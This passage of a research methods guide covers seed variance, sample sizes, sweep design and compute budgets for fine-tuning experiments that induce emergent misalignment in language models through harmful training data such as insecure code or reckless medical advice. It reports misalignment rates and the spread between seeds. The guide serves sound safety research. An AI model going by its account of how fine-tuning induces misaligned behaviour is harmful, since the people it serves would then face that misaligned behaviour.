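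Larger models can vary as much between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three LoRA runs on a 35B MoE model that differed only in seed and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. The low-scoring model failed to write the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Formatting errors, rather than lost ability, may therefore explain much of its lower score, and a researcher would find them by reading some of the answers.

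In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the widest swings on small sets of competition problems. One of these sets has 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Many published gains from reinforcement learning on a 1.5B model fell within the starting model's run-to-run variation. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on such sets. They also saw the same model's score change by up to 8 points between computer clusters, so both arms of an experiment should use the same hardware and software for evaluation.

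Those repeats all used finished models, so they don't measure how much the training itself varies. *SD-Search* (2026) measured this more directly by training a 3B model five times with each of two reinforcement learning methods for answering questions with a search tool. The average over seven benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, but on the smallest benchmark, which has 125 questions, it was 2 to 3 points. For a supervised method, the standard deviation of the average was 0.7 points. Five seeds are too few to establish such a small difference, though *SD-Search* interprets it as a sign that supervised training is more stable.

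### How often one run per arm misleads

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much results varied on five image, text and biology tasks, then used those measurements to simulate comparisons between two methods. Its rule for single runs accepted a method as better if it led by about two standard deviations, the typical size of a published improvement. This rule produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. The models were much smaller than today's language models, but the arithmetic applies to any experiment with the same ratio of effect to noise.

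Their measurements also show that changing only the starting values understates how much results vary. In most of the tasks, drawing a different sample of training data caused more than twice as much variance as changing the starting values. A safety finding based on one set of 6,000 examples doesn't account for that variance. A cheap remedy is to train each seed on a different random 90% of the examples, with matching subsets in both arms.

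### How many runs a comparison needs

A test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference if that difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With n runs per arm and a standard deviation of σ between runs, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives

$$n \approx 2 \times 2.8^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

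where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If the results spread by 2 points between seeds and the expected difference is 2 points, each arm needs about 16 runs. Halving the difference to 1 point raises this to 64.

The next table applies the rule to a 2-point difference, using the spreads from the studies above. The first row uses a standard deviation of about 1.4, implied by the interval that Alderete and colleagues published for their 15-seed comparison.

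| Study | Standard deviation | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Alderete and colleagues, 400M classifier | about 1.4 | 8 |
| *SD-Search*, 3B, reinforcement learning | 0.8 | 3 |
| Fraser and colleagues, 1B, most extreme case | about 4 | about 60 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 35B MoE | 4.4 | 78 |

The rule slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when n is small. For a difference of two standard deviations, it gives four runs per arm, but a t-test needs six. Three seeds per arm, a common choice, can reliably detect only differences of about three standard deviations or more.

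A standard deviation measured from three runs is very uncertain. The 35B model's standard deviation of 4.4 points has a 95% interval of 2.3 to 28 points. Planning with five or more pilot runs is safer, and they can count towards the final comparison if nothing changes afterward.

The two arms may also vary by different amounts. A control model might give almost no misaligned answers with any seed, while the harmful arm's rate varies widely from seed to seed. Each arm then needs about 8(σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ² runs, and extra runs are more useful in the arm that varies more.

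### Pairing runs by seed

Pairing means training both arms with the same seed, so that they share the order of the examples and the starting values of the adapter. It works best if the datasets correspond line by line, for instance with secure and insecure answers to the same requests. The researcher then analyses the difference within each pair. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs is

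$$n \approx 16\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, each arm needs 8 runs instead of 16. The correlation may well be close to zero in reinforcement learning, because paired runs soon train on different answers. Pairing takes no extra compute, but the budget should still cover 16 runs per arm until pilot runs have shown that fewer are enough.

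### Giving both arms the same sweep

A sweep can create an apparent difference between two identical arms. The best of six equally good settings will, on average, score 1.27 standard deviations above the mean by luck. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, an arm that tries six learning rates and reports the best will seem to beat an arm that tries one by about 2.5 points on average. Both arms therefore need the same number of settings and the same number of seeds per setting.

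In a safety experiment, choosing the learning rate that gives the most misaligned answers exaggerates the effect, while choosing by the loss on held-out examples of the training task doesn't favour either conclusion. The final comparison should then use new seeds, because the selected run's result was partly due to luck.

Most teams run one sweep and use the chosen settings for all later seeds. In tests by Bouthillier and colleagues, this took 21 hours for 100 measurements, while a new sweep for each took 1,070. The cheaper method has a limit, because all the runs share whatever luck the single sweep had. If this gives them a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

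$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

which never falls below ρσ². At ρ = 0.1, a hundred runs are worth about nine independent ones. Varying the data sample, the order and the starting values together lowered this correlation at no extra cost in most of their tasks.

### Pricing a full grid

The computing cost of a study is

$$\text{models} \times \text{datasets} \times \text{settings} \times \text{seeds} \times \text{cost per run}$$

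with the control data counted among the datasets. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, provide a realistic example. They made models misaligned with harmful data from 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or financial summaries. They then retrained each of the 12 misaligned models on good data from each combination, and almost every choice of good data restored alignment. That second step alone takes 144 runs per base model. A LoRA run on a 7B to 14B model took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or H200, so the 144 runs cost about $190 to $720 at $3.99 an hour.

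All these fine-tuning runs used the same seed, 42. The table shows what it would cost to add seeds, or to run the same grid with the more expensive kinds of training priced in earlier sections. The 70B run uses 10 million tokens on three eight-GPU nodes and includes half an hour of startup. The reinforcement learning runs are the standard ones, with 320,000 answers from an 8B model on rented H100s.

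| Kind of run | Cost per run | 144 runs, 1 seed | 5 seeds | 16 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 7B to 14B | $1.33 to $5 | $190 to $720 | $960 to $3,600 | $3,100 to $11,500 |
| Full fine-tuning, 70B | $60 | $8,600 | $43,000 | $137,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000-token answers | $260 | $37,000 | $187,000 | $599,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, 16,000-token answers | $10,300 | $1.5 million | $7.4 million | $24 million |

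A small group can afford the LoRA grid even with 16 seeds. Full fine-tuning at 70B with five seeds uses up a typical grant, and the grid with long reasoning outputs is too expensive even with one seed. A single comparison of two arms with five seeds each costs $103,000 with 16,000-token answers but $2,600 with 2,000-token answers, so it is worth looking for a task on which the behaviour appears in short outputs.

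### Reducing the number of runs

A sweep can often use a smaller model or a sample of the data to rule out bad learning rates and find bugs, but the chosen rate still needs to be checked on the target model. The safety effect may not appear in the smaller model. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models above 200B, so a null result at 8B would be weak evidence about their largest models.

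Stopping poor settings early saves about half the cost of a sweep. A researcher might train eight learning rates for a quarter of the steps, continue the best four to the halfway point, and finish only the best two. This takes the computing time of four full runs instead of eight. Researchers should rank the settings by how well the model learns the training task. Ranking by misalignment could discard the wrong runs, because the effect Schreiber and Goldstein measured became significant only after step 8 in some 40-step runs and step 36 in others. LoRA's slow start can also make a low learning rate look worse than it is.

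The same shortcut is harmful in the main comparison. A researcher who tests for significance after each of five equal batches of seeds and stops at the first significant result gets a false positive about 14% of the time instead of 5%. It is better to fix the number of seeds in advance and finish every run.

Most of the seeds should go to the main comparison. A wide grid with one seed per cell can help identify settings to study further, but the researcher should repeat the interesting cells with new seeds before claiming anything about them. For a LoRA experiment at up to $5 a run, 16 seeds in each of two arms cost at most $160.

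A wide grid can also support a general claim without repeated seeds. Askin and colleagues conclude that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same topic. This claim rests on averages over 12 separately trained models for each of three base models, so one unlucky seed can't produce it, though it could distort the result in a single cell of the grid.

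### A complete budget for a LoRA study

Suppose a team wants to compare harmful data with control data on two 8B models and two subjects, and expects the effect to be as large as the spread between seeds. The costs in the table are based on $5 per LoRA run and $3 per full fine-tuning run.

| Part of the study | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep: 5 learning rates × 2 arms × 2 models × 2 subjects | 40 | $200 |
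| Main comparison: 16 seeds × 2 arms × 2 models × 2 subjects | 128 | $640 |
| Other LoRA ranks: 4 ranks × 2 arms × 3 seeds | 24 | $120 |
| Full fine-tuning check: 3 learning rates and 5 seeds × 2 arms | 16 | $50 |
| Failed, discarded and exploratory runs | about as many again | $1,010 |
| Generating and judging answers | – | $150 to $1,330 |
| Total | | $2,200 to $3,400 |

The allowance for failed runs is based on the chain-of-thought monitorability study, which cost about twice as much in total as its final runs alone. Evaluation follows Askin and colleagues, who sampled 960 answers per model on their broad test and had a judge model assess each one twice. For 208 models, that is about 400,000 judgements. If each uses 1,000 tokens, they would cost around $130 with the cheap grader priced earlier and $1,300 with the strong one, which is more than the cost of all the planned training runs.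 A good compromise is to use the cheap grader for every answer and the strong one to check a random sample.

The main comparison has four tests, one for each pairing of model and subject. To limit the chance of any false positive across all four to 5%, the team should test each at 1.25%, which raises the multiplier in the sample-size rule from 16 to about 22. The extra 48 runs cost $240.

### Reading a result from a single seed

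A test of the training data's effect has to count each trained model as one observation. If it counts each answer instead, even a very small p-value from a single-seed comparison doesn't show that the data caused the difference. Suppose two control models, trained on the same data with different seeds, give 1% and 3% misaligned answers. With 800 answers from each, an ordinary test finds a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). The models do differ, but the data can't be the cause, since both were trained on the same data.

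Null results from a single run deserve the most suspicion. If a defence was tried once and no misalignment appeared, another seed might have produced it, as happened with three of the models in the first table. Rankings of several methods are nearly as unreliable when the scores are close, and so is the most extreme cell in a large grid. Among 144 cells with no real differences, the highest will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and about seven will appear significant at the 5% level.

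The choice of test questions can bias a result in the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the eight questions in the original emergent misalignment study were picked afterward because they showed interesting behaviour. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was about 20% on these questions, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

One seed can be enough when the effect is many times larger than any plausible spread between seeds. In the previous section, for example, 22% of answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice, compared with 1% after good advice. Schreiber and Goldstein also found misalignment in all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice. A second seed would mainly help show whether the true rate after bad advice is nearer 15% or 30%.
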